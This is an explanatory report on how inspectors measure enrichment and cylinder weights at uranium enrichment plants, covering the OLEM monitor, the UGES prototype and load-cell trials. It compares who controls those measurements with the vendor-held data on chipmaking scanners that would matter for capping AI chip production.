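# Inspector-owned instruments at uranium enrichment plants compared with vendor data from chipmaking scanners

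## What is being measured, and who owns the measurement?

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records that international inspectors use to check that civil nuclear material stays out of weapons. Uranium enrichment plants get close attention because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Inspectors cannot be in the plants all the time, so they also rely on unattended instruments, which measure and store data without an inspector present. Some of these instruments belong to the inspectors, and others are shared with the plant operator. Anyone who wants to limit the production of chips for artificial intelligence (AI) faces a similar problem with lithography scanners, the machines that print circuits onto silicon. No inspectorate has instruments on these scanners, and outsiders get their information about them from the companies that build or run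 them.

### From feed cylinder to product cylinder

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that drives fission in most reactors. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share. Most power reactors use fuel with 2–5% uranium-235. Uranium is classed as low-enriched below 20% and highly enriched at 20% or above. Weapons-grade uranium is around 90% or more.

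Plants enrich uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride, or UF6. It turns to gas at moderate temperatures, and since fluorine has only one natural isotope, any difference in mass between two molecules comes from the uranium. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), a training manual for new inspectors, describes how the material moves through a plant. Feed arrives as a solid in steel cylinders that hold up to about 12.5 tonnes. Workers place a cylinder in a station that heats the solid into gas, which flows through a pressure-reduction station into header pipes that each serve many centrifuges. Inside each centrifuge, a rotor spins fast enough to press the heavier molecules toward its wall, so one outgoing stream is slightly richer in uranium-235 and the other slightly poorer.

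A single centrifuge enriches natural uranium only slightly, from 0.71% to 0.87% in Whitaker's worked example. Engineers therefore connect centrifuges into a group called a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment stage by stage and in parallel to carry more gas. Enriched gas leaves from one end and depleted gas from the other. The headers of several cascades join into larger unit headers, which run to the withdrawal stations, where the gas freezes onto cold surfaces. When reheated, the enriched gas fills product cylinders of about 2.3 tonnes, and the depleted gas, called tails, fills much larger ones.

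The cascade in that example has 7,896 centrifuges in eleven stages. Each day it takes in 463 kg of uranium and yields 80 kg of product at 2.87% and 383 kg of tails at 0.259%. Two equations tie the streams together:

feed = product + tails

feed × feed enrichment = (product × product enrichment) + (tails × tails enrichment)

In kilograms per day, the balance is 463 = 80 + 383 for total uranium and 3.29 = 2.30 + 0.99 for uranium-235. To check both balances, an inspector needs the weight and enrichment level of each of the three streams. Inspectors can't get these by looking at the machines, because all the centrifuges in a cascade are physically identical and, as Whitaker points out, nobody can tell by eye how enriched the gas inside them is or how fast it flows.

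A material balance can close even when the operator has reported false enrichments. Suppose the product was really 3.2% uranium-235 and the tails 0.19%, but the operator reported 2.87% and 0.259%. The weights would be the same, and the uranium-235 would add up with either pair of figures. Inspectors can only catch this with an enrichment figure that did not come from the operator.

### What inspectors are trying to catch

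The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna, set out its aims for these plants in a model safeguards approach of June 2006. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory report *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5" Sch40 SS Pipe* lists them. Inspectors should detect, in good time:

- diversion of significant quantities of natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium from the declared flow;
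- use of the plant to make undeclared low-enriched product from undeclared feed;
- use of the plant to enrich uranium above the declared maximum, and above all to make highly enriched uranium.

*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) puts "significant" at 75 kg of contained uranium-235 for diverted natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, and "in good time" at within a year. That is not much uranium at commercial scale. Whitaker calculates that a product cylinder with 2,260 kg of UF6 at 4.25% enrichment holds about 65 kg of uranium-235, so one full cylinder and a small part of another would reach the threshold.

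Inspectors who check only declared cylinders will miss undeclared production, however carefully they weigh. If an operator connects a feed cylinder that appears in no record and takes the product away in another unrecorded cylinder, every declared cylinder still weighs what it should and both equations still balance. To detect this, inspectors need some way to observe the stations where cylinders connect, or the pipes.

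For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect 25 kg of contained uranium-235 within one month, and the size of modern plants makes this goal the hardest to meet. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) models a plant big enough to fuel about thirty large reactors, divided into eight units. The paper estimates that if the operator re-piped one unit to make weapons-grade uranium and fed it from the other seven, it could produce about twelve such quantities a month, or seventeen with a ten-day stock of low-enriched uranium. The estimate is offered only as a rough guide and leaves out the time needed for re-piping. Even so, a monthly visit looks slow compared with that rate of production.

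According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), inspectors verify the full inventory once a year and usually carry out interim inspections every month, or unannounced ones several times a year. They may also enter the cascade halls at times the operator cannot predict, under Limited Frequency Unannounced Access. They aim to have all receipts and shipments available for checking and to verify a random sample of at least 20% of the flow. The guide also lists ways an operator might hide misuse, including falsely reporting its own measurements, miscalibrating weighing and flow equipment, and tampering with IAEA equipment. Most of these methods interfere with measurement, and how easy each one is depends a good deal on who owns the instrument.

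### The IAEA and Euratom

The IAEA's counterpart is the state, which under a comprehensive safeguards agreement places all its nuclear material under safeguards, reports on it, and lets the agency verify the reports. The operator supplies the underlying information, but usually through a national authority. Durst and colleagues describe design information as passing from the operator to that authority and then to the IAEA.

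Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, deals with the companies directly. The European Commission is its inspectorate, and Article 77 of the founding treaty obliges the Commission to ensure that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its intended use (European Commission, 2025). *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (European Commission, 2025), published in June 2025, requires operators to keep measurement and calibration data, open their original operating records to inspectors, and normally report every inventory change within fifteen days of the end of the month. Article 81 of the treaty gives inspectors access "at all times" to places, data and people, as far as safeguards require it (*Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016). *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy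 Community (EURATOM)* (Kilb, 2015) compares the Commission's legal powers to those it holds in competition law, and contrasts them with the position of a classic international organisation such as the IAEA.

In most of the European Union, Euratom and the IAEA both have inspection duties at the same plant. A 1973 agreement between Euratom, its non-nuclear-weapon members and the IAEA, in force since 1977, governs how they work together. Some inspections are joint; the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* described such visits while Britain was still a member. Both inspectorates also use seals, surveillance tools and measuring equipment developed by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, according to *EU Contributions to Safeguards* (2022), a factsheet from the EU's diplomatic service. Because two inspectorates and an operator all want readings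 from the same cylinder, sharing a sensor is an obvious way to avoid duplicate equipment, but it also means that no single party controls the sensor completely.

### Scanners and fabs

A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It builds each chip in layers, and a scanner sets the pattern for most of them. The scanner projects the image of a patterned plate, called a mask or reticle, onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating, sweeping across one small field at a time until it has covered the wafer. Other machines etch the wafer, deposit material on it and clean it, and the wafer returns to a scanner for the next layer. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

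Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with wavelengths of 248 or 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometre light and can print finer features in a single exposure. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. It also dominates the market for advanced DUV machines, where its main established rival is Nikon of Japan. Canon sells less advanced DUV machines, and Chinese firms are developing their own. Buyers include TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Many buyers make chips to other firms' designs, so their production records may contain customers' secrets as well as their own.

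Several policy proposals include some form of cap on AI chip production. Inspectors enforcing one would need information about these machines because they are a bottleneck in the supply chain. Finished chips are small, numerous and easy to ship, while advanced scanners are enormous and come from very few makers. Scanners also have to expose every advanced wafer many times, so the number of exposures puts a ceiling on how many chips a fab could have made. But the same scanner can print phone processors and AI processors, much as the same centrifuges can serve a reactor or a bomb, so an inspector would need some evidence of what was on the wafers as well as a count of them.

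### Five degrees of control

Data about a centrifuge plant or a scanner can reach an inspector by different routes. The scale below ranks these routes from most to least inspector control and lists, for each one, the people who could change the data along the way.

1. Inspector-owned instrument. The inspectorate supplies the device, seals it and controls its data. The leading example is the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM), which measures the enrichment of gas in a header pipe and has pressure sensors inside an IAEA tamper-indicating enclosure. The inspectorate's own staff could alter its data, and so could a supplier who got at the parts before installation. An operator would have to get past the seals and the data protection without leaving a trace.

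2. Joint-use equipment. The inspectorate shares a device with the operator, or with a state or regional authority. Load cells, which weigh cylinders continuously while they empty or fill, are the usual case; Goldston and colleagues regard them as shared by nature and therefore not fully independent. The operator's staff or maintenance contractors could interfere with the sensor, its calibration or the wiring ahead of the point where the inspectorate's protected branch begins. So could another authority with access to the device.

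3. Operator data in the inspector's custody. The operator makes the measurement, then deposits the result where it can no longer be withdrawn. At some enrichment plants this is an electronic "mailbox": the operator enters each change of inventory, typically within a day, and keeps the cylinder in a set place for a set time in case inspectors choose to check it. The operator can falsify anything up to the moment of deposit. After that, only someone on the inspectorate's side, or an intruder into its system, could change the entry.

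4. Data held and reported by the operator or vendor. The company keeps the records and shows or sends them to the inspector. Anyone there with the right access could edit them, at any time until the inspector takes a copy. Where a machine's maker holds the data, there are two companies to consider, since the customer could alter it before it leaves the site and the maker could alter it afterwards. Existing scanner data starts out here.

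5. Bare declaration. The inspector receives a statement with no underlying record. Whoever writes it can put in anything, and so can any official who passes it on.

An operator's unverified declaration can undermine much better evidence from instruments. Goldston and colleagues point out that an operator planning to re-pipe a unit could tell the IAEA that the unit was off line for maintenance. The IAEA would then expect the enrichment monitors and load cells to show no activity. If such notices were frequent, visiting the cascade hall to check each one would be a heavy burden.

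The scale ranks control, which is not the same as accuracy. For weighing full cylinders, the IAEA considers the operator's own accountancy scales the main and most accurate method, and inspectors test those scales with reference weights that they can keep under seal on site. An inspectorate that insisted on owning all its instruments would pay more and might measure less accurately. Even equipment the IAEA owns depends on the operator for floor space, power and usually a data line.

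Seals cannot protect a reading from what happens in the pipework before the gas reaches the sensor. Plants keep portable feed and withdrawal carts for start-up and maintenance, and Whitaker warns that someone could use them to run a single cascade separately from the rest of the plant. An enrichment monitor on the unit header would still give correct readings, but only for gas that had not passed through that cascade.

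## How does an online enrichment monitor work?

The IAEA mounts the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) on the outside of a header pipe. Without one, inspectors have to take gas samples and have them analysed, and the results can take up to three weeks, according to *OLEM* (2016), an article by the US National Nuclear Security Administration. OLEM runs continuously and can report a new figure about every two hours. American national laboratories began developing prototypes in 2011. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016) describes the field units that the IAEA then engineered itself. The IAEA first installed them in 2016, at Natanz in Iran.

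### From gamma rays to enrichment

Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and uranium-238 does not. When one of these rays strikes OLEM's sodium iodide crystal, the crystal gives off a flash of light whose brightness depends on the ray's energy. A light sensor turns each flash into an electrical pulse, and the electronics count the pulses at each energy. A heavy metal collar around the crystal, called a collimator, blocks most rays from outside the stretch of pipe in front of it.

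The count rate at 186 keV shows how much uranium-235 is in front of the detector. Enrichment is a share, though, and thin gas that is rich in uranium-235 can give exactly the same count as dense gas that is poor in it. The monitor's software therefore needs the density of the gas as well, which it calculates from pressure and temperature. At the low pressures in these pipes UF6 behaves almost like an ideal gas, so

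density = 5.65 × pressure ÷ temperature

with density in milligrams per cubic centimetre, pressure in Torr (the atmosphere is about 760 Torr) and temperature in kelvin. Gas at 40 Torr and 330 K, or 57°C, has a density of about 0.68 mg/cm³. The temperature comes from sensors on the outside of the pipe.

The Oak Ridge report *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5" Sch40 SS Pipe* gives the full equation:

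E = K × (R − B) ÷ ρ

E is the enrichment, R the total count rate and ρ the gas density. B is the background, the part of the count rate that does not come from the gas in the pipe. K is a calibration constant that depends on the pipe, the detector and the range of energies the software counts. Engineers find K by measuring gas of known enrichment in the same type of pipe.

### Separating the gas from the pipe wall

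Most of the background usually comes from the pipe. UF6 reacts with traces of water from leaking air and with the oxide on aluminium pipes, leaving a solid uranium compound on the wall. *Advancing The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Capability* (Ely, Guerrero and colleagues, 2021) explains that this deposit gives off the same 186 keV rays as the gas, so the rays' energy can't be used to tell which source they came from.

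Even thin deposits on the pipe wall can noticeably distort the enrichment reading. Smith, Jarman and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-Line Enrichment Monitor*, cite measurements in the header pipes of a working centrifuge plant, where deposits grew at about 90 micrograms per square centimetre a year in the first months and later at about 50. The thickest had reached about 650 micrograms per square centimetre. They calculate that gas at 3.0% enrichment and 40 Torr, in a pipe with a deposit of 1,000 micrograms per square centimetre, would produce a total of about 35 counts per second, including about 10 from the deposit. Software that ignored the deposit would report this gas as 4.2% enriched.

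Changes in pressure offer a way to find the background. In many modern plants, gas freezes directly into a chilled cylinder at the withdrawal station. When workers connect a cold, empty cylinder, the pressure in the header pipe drops sharply, then climbs as the cylinder fills. In the case Smith and colleagues model, it rises from 10 to 50 Torr over ten hours. The signal from the gas rises with the pressure, while the background from the wall stays the same.

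Suppose, using invented numbers, that the detector records 150 counts per second when the gas density is 1.0, in arbitrary units, and 130 when it is 0.8. The count falls by 20 when the density falls by 0.2, so the gas contributes 100 counts per second for each unit of density. At a density of 1.0, the gas accounts for 100 of the 150 counts, and the other 50 are background. If K is 0.045 for this pipe, the enrichment is 0.045 × (150 − 50) ÷ 1.0 = 4.5%. Without subtracting the background, the result would be 6.75%.

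Because real counts fluctuate, two readings would not be enough, so the simulated monitor fits a straight line through 60 ten-minute readings taken over ten hours. The slope of the line is proportional to enrichment, and its value at zero density is the background. This works only if the enrichment and the deposit both stay steady while the pressure changes. If the enrichment drifted upwards as the cylinder filled, the line would be too steep and the background estimate too low.

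Smith and colleagues considered other corrections. Operators analyse gas samples with mass spectrometers for process control, and inspectors could use the results to set the background correction, but they would then have to trust the operator. Smith and colleagues suggest using this method only for an occasional check, perhaps once a year, or for pipes where the pressure hardly changes. The monitor could also track a 63.3 keV gamma ray from thorium-234, which builds up in old deposits but has had little time to form in fresh gas. However, thorium-234 comes from uranium-238, so its buildup is only an indirect measure of the uranium-235 on the wall.

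The effect of a pressure reading error on the result depends on the type of error. The table continues the same example, using the faulty gauge's readings both to fit the line and to calculate the enrichment.

| Pressure gauge | Densities used | Background found | Enrichment reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 and 0.8 | 50 | 4.5% |
| Reads 10% too high | 1.1 and 0.88 | 50 | 4.1% |
| Reads too high by a fixed 0.1 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 40 | 4.5% |

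Once all the readings in the fit contain a fixed offset, it becomes part of the background and the enrichment is still correct. But with a proportional error, 4.5% gas reads as about 4.1%, even though the points still lie on a perfect straight line and the background looks normal. The gamma count at 186 keV would not reveal the mistake.

### Tests with real gas

Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the OLEM components in August 2014 on a closed loop of pipe, with a pump circulating UF6 past the detector. The team used gas at 0.71%, 2.97%, 4.62%, 6.0% and 93.7% enrichment, each at three to seven pressures. They recorded a spectrum every ten minutes and averaged the results for each steady pressure. They calculated K using only the 4.62% gas, which had the most pressure points and gave the most consistent data. They kept the other four enrichments as a check.

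The team concluded that K was consistent across the whole range, though their tabulated counts suggest it was slightly less so. The simplest of the several ways OLEM's software can process a spectrum is to add up every count around the 186 keV peak. With the published constant for that method, the 93.7% gas comes out at about 94%, but the 6.0% gas at its highest pressure comes out between 5.5% and 5.6%. Another method, which first subtracts the counts beneath the peak, gives almost exactly the right value for the 6.0% gas but about 100% for the 93.7% gas. Both methods use the same density figures, so a bad pressure reading cannot explain why they disagree. Weapons-grade uranium would still be recognisable with errors of 7% or so, but they are too large for a precise uranium-235 balance.

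The pressure readings were also uncertain by about 1 Torr, which is between 7% and 16% of the 6 to 15 Torr at which the team measured the 93.7% gas. The team used an infrared instrument to check how much of the gas was UF6, because cylinders can contain other gases that a pressure gauge cannot distinguish from it. During the runs, some UF6 slowly turned into hydrogen fluoride, though too little to affect the results. In a plant, any such contaminant would make the calculated UF6 density too high and the calculated enrichment too low.

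The conditions were also very clean. The team treated the loop with fluorine and heated the pipe beforehand, and they discarded data that they judged unreliable after several mishaps. They tested the background correction on computer-generated data instead, simulating gas at 5% enrichment with a background that either jumped or rose and fell in a wave. The average results were between 4.98% and 5.01%. This is good evidence that the software calculates correctly, but weaker evidence of how well the correction would work on pipes with years of deposits.

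### How accurate is it likely to be?

The IAEA's targets for OLEM's total uncertainty are 1% of the measured value for product, 2% for feed and 3% for tails. For product at 4.5% enrichment, the target is 0.045 percentage points. To see whether the design could meet these targets, Smith and colleagues, mostly at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, built a "virtual OLEM" that generates artificial gamma, pressure and temperature data. They compared it with measurements from an earlier Oak Ridge test on a wider aluminium pipe. The simulated count rates were 5–7% below the measured rates for gas at 0.71% and 6.0% enrichment, and about 30% below for gas at 0.20%, which is typical of tails. The team attributes the larger gap mainly to imperfect background correction in the measurements and small differences between the two set-ups.

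For small, independent errors, the uncertainty in enrichment follows from the measurement equation:

(σE ÷ E)² = (σP ÷ P)² + (σT ÷ T)² + (σR² + σB²) ÷ (R − B)²

Each σ is the uncertainty in the quantity next to it, where P is pressure and T is temperature. The last term contributes most of the uncertainty. Its denominator is the signal from the gas alone, so when the pressure falls to a quarter, the same error in the background has four times the effect.

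The team simulated 3,000 cylinder fills for each of eight combinations of enrichment and deposit thickness. In clean pipes and at high pressure, the random error was well within the IAEA's targets. With thick deposits and low pressure, background uncertainty was the main source of error, and the monitor might not meet the targets, especially for feed and tails.

Tails are hard to measure because they contain so little uranium-235. In one simulated pipe with gas at 0.2% enrichment and a thick deposit, the background was 1.31 counts per second, and the gas added 3.40 counts per second for each milligram per cubic centimetre of gas density. At 10 Torr, the gas would add only about 0.6 counts per second, less than half the background. Over two hours, random variation in the counts alone would give an error of about 2.7%, leaving little room for other errors within the 3% target. Averaging over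 a whole cylinder would help, since the monitor takes several readings while the cylinder fills.

Averaging can't remove an error that is the same every time, and the simulations left out such errors, including instrument drift, a wrong calibration constant and an inaccurate model of gas density. The Oak Ridge team's figures for K have uncertainties of 1.3% to 2.6%, depending on the method, so a monitor that relied on them could miss the 1% product target even with no other errors. In a field trial at the Capenhurst enrichment plant in England, a related monitor from Los Alamos National Laboratory produced jumps of around 2% in measured enrichment, possibly because of clock errors. The summary in *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* is otherwise positive.

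There is a more general reason to treat the modelled figures as a best case. Croft, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *OR14-V-Uncertainty-PD2La Uncertainty Quantification for Nuclear Safeguards and Nondestructive Assay Final Report*, found that specialists in radiation measurement have consistently underestimated their uncertainties, often by neglecting some source of error. Croft and colleagues add that the reliability of such estimates is even less clear for complicated instruments that run unattended and share equipment with an operator.

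Smith and colleagues also simulated three situations in which the background correction goes wrong:

- The pressure hardly changes. With a range of only 10.3 to 12.8 Torr, the fit had too little to work with, and the reported enrichment rose and fell in a cycle although the real enrichment was constant.
- The background suddenly jumps, as it might if workers parked a uranium cylinder near the detector. After a tenfold jump the monitor first reported enrichment that was far too high, then briefly too low, and took eight to ten hours to recover.
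- The background grows steadily. A tenfold rise over 120 hours caused a false jump in enrichment every ten hours, in step with the filling of each cylinder.

The second case could presumably happen in reverse. If workers removed a cylinder that had stood near the detector for days, the software would keep subtracting the cylinder's counts and, for several hours, report an enrichment below the true one. To interpret a sudden change, inspectors would need to know what was near the pipe, for instance from cameras. Swamping the detector with a different radioactive source would be harder, because the source would raise the total background or add its own peak, such as caesium-137's at 662 keV.

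### The earlier monitors

*On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Ely, Lebrun and colleagues, 2014) acknowledges that the IAEA had two earlier devices to learn from. Both used radiation to measure the amount of uranium in the pipe, so neither needed a pressure gauge.

The Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO) came out of a British programme supporting IAEA safeguards. Baker, Dekker and colleagues, in *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants*, report tests at Urenco's enrichment plants at Capenhurst and at Almelo in the Netherlands. CEMO only showed whether the gas was above 20% enrichment. It sat on the outlet pipe of an individual cascade and used a radioactive source to shine radiation through the pipe and measure the gas density. Because the gas there is at low pressure, the signal was too weak for precise measurement. Having to replace the source also made maintenance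 awkward.

With a CEMO monitor on every cascade, inspectors could catch a single cascade making highly enriched uranium. OLEM sits further along, on the unit header. *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring*, by OLEM's Oak Ridge designers, acknowledges that OLEM would not directly detect a cascade isolated for this purpose.

The IAEA accepted this because of cost and access. A plant with eight units of ten cascades would need 80 CEMOs. *A Robust Infrastructure Design for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant Unattended Online Enrichment*, also from Oak Ridge, estimates that up to 24 OLEM detectors would cover the feed, product and tails headers of all eight units. The headers also run outside the cascade halls, so technicians can reach the equipment more easily and operators have fewer secrets to protect. A pump raises the gas pressure in the headers to a few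 tens of Torr, which makes the signal much stronger.

The Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor (CHEM) was a portable instrument that measured the enrichment of uranium gas in a pipe. According to *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, inspectors used it at the Portsmouth plant in the United States to confirm that the government had blended surplus highly enriched uranium down to low-enriched uranium. A cooled germanium detector counted the 186 keV gamma rays from uranium-235. A cobalt-57 source made all the uranium in the pipe emit X-rays, which showed the total amount, and the ratio of the two signals gave the enrichment. To correct for deposits on the pipe wall, inspectors turned a slit-shaped collimator 90 degrees, which changed how much of the gas and how much of the wall was in view. CHEM could not monitor a pipe continuously because someone had to be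 there to turn the collimator.

### Who controls the pressure sensor?

OLEM has no radioactive source to replace, but it depends on a pressure reading. Published descriptions differ on where that reading comes from. Goldston and colleagues describe the pressure sensors as sitting inside the IAEA's tamper-indicating enclosure with the rest of the instrument. *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants*, a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, states that the current design uses a pressure sensor shared with the operator.

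Most likely, both arrangements exist as options. The Oak Ridge test report lists a dedicated IAEA sensor and a small device that picks up the signal from one of the operator's gauges. *Monte Carlo Uncertainty Quantification for an Unattended Enrichment Monitor* (Jarman, Smith and colleagues, 2016) gives the same two choices. The drawing of the standard design in Smith and colleagues' paper shows the device on the operator's gauge. The Oak Ridge report adds that the technical measures at each plant will depend on negotiations with the state, so the arrangement may well differ from site to site.

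An OLEM with a dedicated IAEA sensor is an inspector-owned instrument, the highest level on the scale of control. If it gets its density signal from the operator's gauge instead, it is partly joint-use equipment, because the IAEA controls the gamma count but the operator has physical access to the gauge.

A dishonest operator who controlled that gauge could make the monitor understate enrichment. A pressure reading only 11% too high would make 5.0% product look like the declared 4.5%. A much larger false reading could hide weapons-grade uranium. Gas at 90% enrichment and 2 Torr contains as much uranium-235 as gas at 4.5% and 40 Torr, so at the same temperature it gives the same count. If the operator ran the pipe at 2 Torr while the gauge reported 40, the monitor would show ordinary reactor-grade product. Far less material would be reaching the cylinders, so an independent record of their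 weight would reveal the deception.

Rollin Lakis, a safeguards scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that monitoring a centrifuge plant with confidence requires "independent and trusted measurements", including the pressure inside the pipe. An inspectorate could get these in several ways. It could install its own pressure gauge, though a conventional one needs an opening into the operator's pipework. It could take occasional gas samples, since laboratory analysis gives the enrichment without a pressure reading. The Los Alamos team at Capenhurst considered an X-ray source, which would measure the gas directly, much as CEMO did, but would require more equipment. The IAEA has also asked for a way to measure density from outside the pipe, and Pacific Northwest has worked on acoustic sensors for this.

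### A successor that measures the deposit directly

Pacific Northwest has also built a prototype successor to OLEM, the UF6 Gas Enrichment Sensor (UGES), to deal with deposits. James Ely, who leads the project, earlier led the IAEA team that prepared OLEM for use. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (January 2026), Ely explains that correcting OLEM's data for deposits takes a second round of processing by expert analysts and adds to the uncertainty.

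UGES replaces the single sodium iodide crystal with an array of smaller detectors made of cadmium zinc telluride, and it uses two different collimators. Each collimator gives the detectors behind it a different mixture of gas and wall, so one set of counts can correct the other. Suppose that the gas and the deposit contribute 100 and 50 counts per second to the first set of detectors, for a total of 150. Suppose also that calibration has shown that the second set picks up half as much of the gas signal and 80% as much of the deposit signal. Its total is then 90. That gives two equations:

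gas + deposit = 150

0.5 × gas + 0.8 × deposit = 90

The only solution is 100 for the gas and 50 for the deposit. The method is similar to CHEM's rotating slit, except that it takes both measurements at once and nobody has to be there. It also works at constant pressure, without a ten-hour wait for a cylinder to fill. It depends on calibration, and a patchy deposit could distort the result if the calibration assumed an even one.

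Other researchers had already shown that the idea could work. *Multi-detector system approach for unattended uranium enrichment monitoring* (2018) presents a Los Alamos prototype with one detector that mainly picked up the gas and another that mainly picked up the deposit. UGES uses this approach in a device that weighs less than 30 pounds (about 14 kg), roughly half as much as OLEM.

After laboratory tests, Ely's team visited the IAEA Centre of Excellence for Safeguards and Non-Proliferation at Capenhurst in August 2025 to prepare a trial there. The centre occupies a decommissioned centrifuge plant now used for testing instruments and training inspectors. It belongs to Urenco, and the governments of the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States take part in it with the IAEA, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst*. The laboratory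 wanted to test UGES on plant pipes and planned to run the trial for months so that deposits could build up, a condition that the clean loop at Oak Ridge could not reproduce.

Nuclear News' *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* (2026) reported that the device would be ready for field testing after the Capenhurst trial. No results from the trial appear to have been published by early December 2026, and the January announcement gave no accuracy figures, so the promised gain in precision remains a design goal. Even if UGES meets that goal, inspectors will still need a reliable figure for the gas density to calculate the enrichment level, because the two collimators only separate the gas signal from the wall signal.

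## What do load cells and flow meters add?

An enrichment monitor measures the percentage of uranium-235, not the amount of uranium. If an operator secretly feeds extra natural uranium into a plant that makes 4.5% product, the extra product is also 4.5%, and the monitor shows nothing unusual. To find the extra material, inspectors need to know how many kilograms went in and how many came out. Load cells under the cylinders can supply those figures, and flow meters on the pipes could help check them.

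### How a hidden cylinder upsets the balance

Let F, P and T be the kilograms of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and let xF, xP and xT be their enrichments. As long as the amount inside the pipes and machines stays steady, the material balance for total uranium is

F = P + T

and for uranium-235,

F × xF = P × xP + T × xT

Replacing T with F − P in the uranium-235 balance and solving for P gives

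P = F × (xF − xT) ÷ (xP − xT)

For 1,000 kg of natural uranium at 0.711% uranium-235, with product at 4.5% and tails at 0.25%, the product mass P is 1,000 × 0.461 ÷ 4.25, or about 108.5 kg. The other 891.5 kg is tails. The feed contains 7.11 kg of uranium-235, of which 4.88 kg leaves in the product and 2.23 kg in the tails.

Now suppose the operator feeds in another 100 kg from a cylinder that appears in no record.

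| | Declared | Actually processed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed (0.711%) | 1,000 kg | 1,100 kg |
| Product (4.5%) | 108.5 kg | 119.3 kg |
| Tails (0.25%) | 891.5 kg | 980.7 kg |

The enrichments are the same in both columns, so OLEM can't distinguish them. Cylinder weights can reveal the extra material, depending on what else the operator hides. If the extra product and tails go into declared cylinders, inspectors will find 1,100 kg coming out of a plant that declared 1,000 kg of feed. If the operator hides the extra product as well, the surplus shrinks to 89.2 kg. If the operator also hides the extra tails, the surplus disappears, and only monitoring at the stations or on the pipes can detect the extra material.

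A full feed cylinder holds far more than this, at roughly 8,450 kg of uranium. By the same formula, that would yield about 917 kg of uranium enriched to 4.5%, containing 41 kg of uranium-235. Two hidden cylinders would yield enough uranium-235 to exceed the IAEA's threshold of 75 kg.

### Recognising a cylinder by its weight

Many modern plants already have load cells in their feed and withdrawal stations, because operators need to know when a cylinder is nearly empty or full. A load cell is a piece of metal that bends slightly under a weight, with sensors that turn the strain into a small voltage. A station often has four, wired to a unit that converts the voltage into kilograms. *Using Process Load Cell Information for IAEA Safeguards at Enrichment Plants*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Glasgow, reports that the IAEA expected these load cells to play a central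 role in safeguards at large centrifuge plants.

With each cylinder, the weight at a tails station jumps from zero to the weight of the empty cylinder, climbs for several days, levels off, and returns to zero when workers take the cylinder away. *A Mock UF6 Feed and Withdrawal System for Testing Safeguards Monitoring Systems* (Krichinsky, Bates and colleagues, 2009) describes a model of a plant's feed and withdrawal area that Oak Ridge built to develop software that recognises such patterns. The model uses water instead of UF6 and works at roughly one-hundredth of the mass of a real plant. Pumps move the water from three feed tanks into a holding tank, which stands in for the centrifuges, and from there it drains into three product tanks and two tails tanks. The researchers can also stage a theft by drawing off a little water at a time through a side line on the product pipe, which is fitted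 with the kind of drip controller that hospitals use for intravenous drugs.

Snow, Garner and Whitaker (2013), in *Developing Load Cell Monitoring on the Mock UF6 Feed and Withdrawal System*, explain how the software interprets the weights. It assigns every reading to one of four states, according to the weight and how fast it is changing. At one of the model's tails stations, the rules are:

- vacant: within 0.5 kg of zero and steady;
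- empty tank: between 0.5 and 50 kg and steady;
- filling: rising by 0.009 to 0.075 kg per second;
- full tank: between 125 and 200 kg and steady.

When a station goes through these states in order, the software counts one cylinder and subtracts the empty weight from the full weight to get the amount transferred. Any other order triggers a warning. An undeclared cylinder that workers handled in the usual way would trigger no warning, because its weight would follow the normal pattern. Inspectors would detect it only by comparing the software's count with the number of cylinders the operator declared.

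Oak Ridge also tried this with people, dividing its staff into "operators" and "inspectors". *Results of Inspections of Operation of the ORNL Mock Feed/Withdrawal System* reports promising results for both checking declarations and detecting diversion. Real operators would have stronger reasons to cheat and much more time to plan how.

### Trials at working plants

In 2009, Oak Ridge tested the method at the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, in a building where workers transferred UF6 between cylinders to combine leftovers or remove contaminants. According to *Results of Continuous Load Cell Monitoring Field Trial for UF6 Withdrawals*, the team monitored two scales for six months while cylinders filled, and used software to pick out the readings that marked significant operations. Krichinsky and colleagues reported during the trial that they had already found both operational events and process anomalies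 in the data.

That is useful evidence that the equipment can work in an industrial plant. However, the trial involved no enrichment. It also could not test a complete mass balance, because the team monitored only two of the four transfer stations and weighed only the cylinders being filled.

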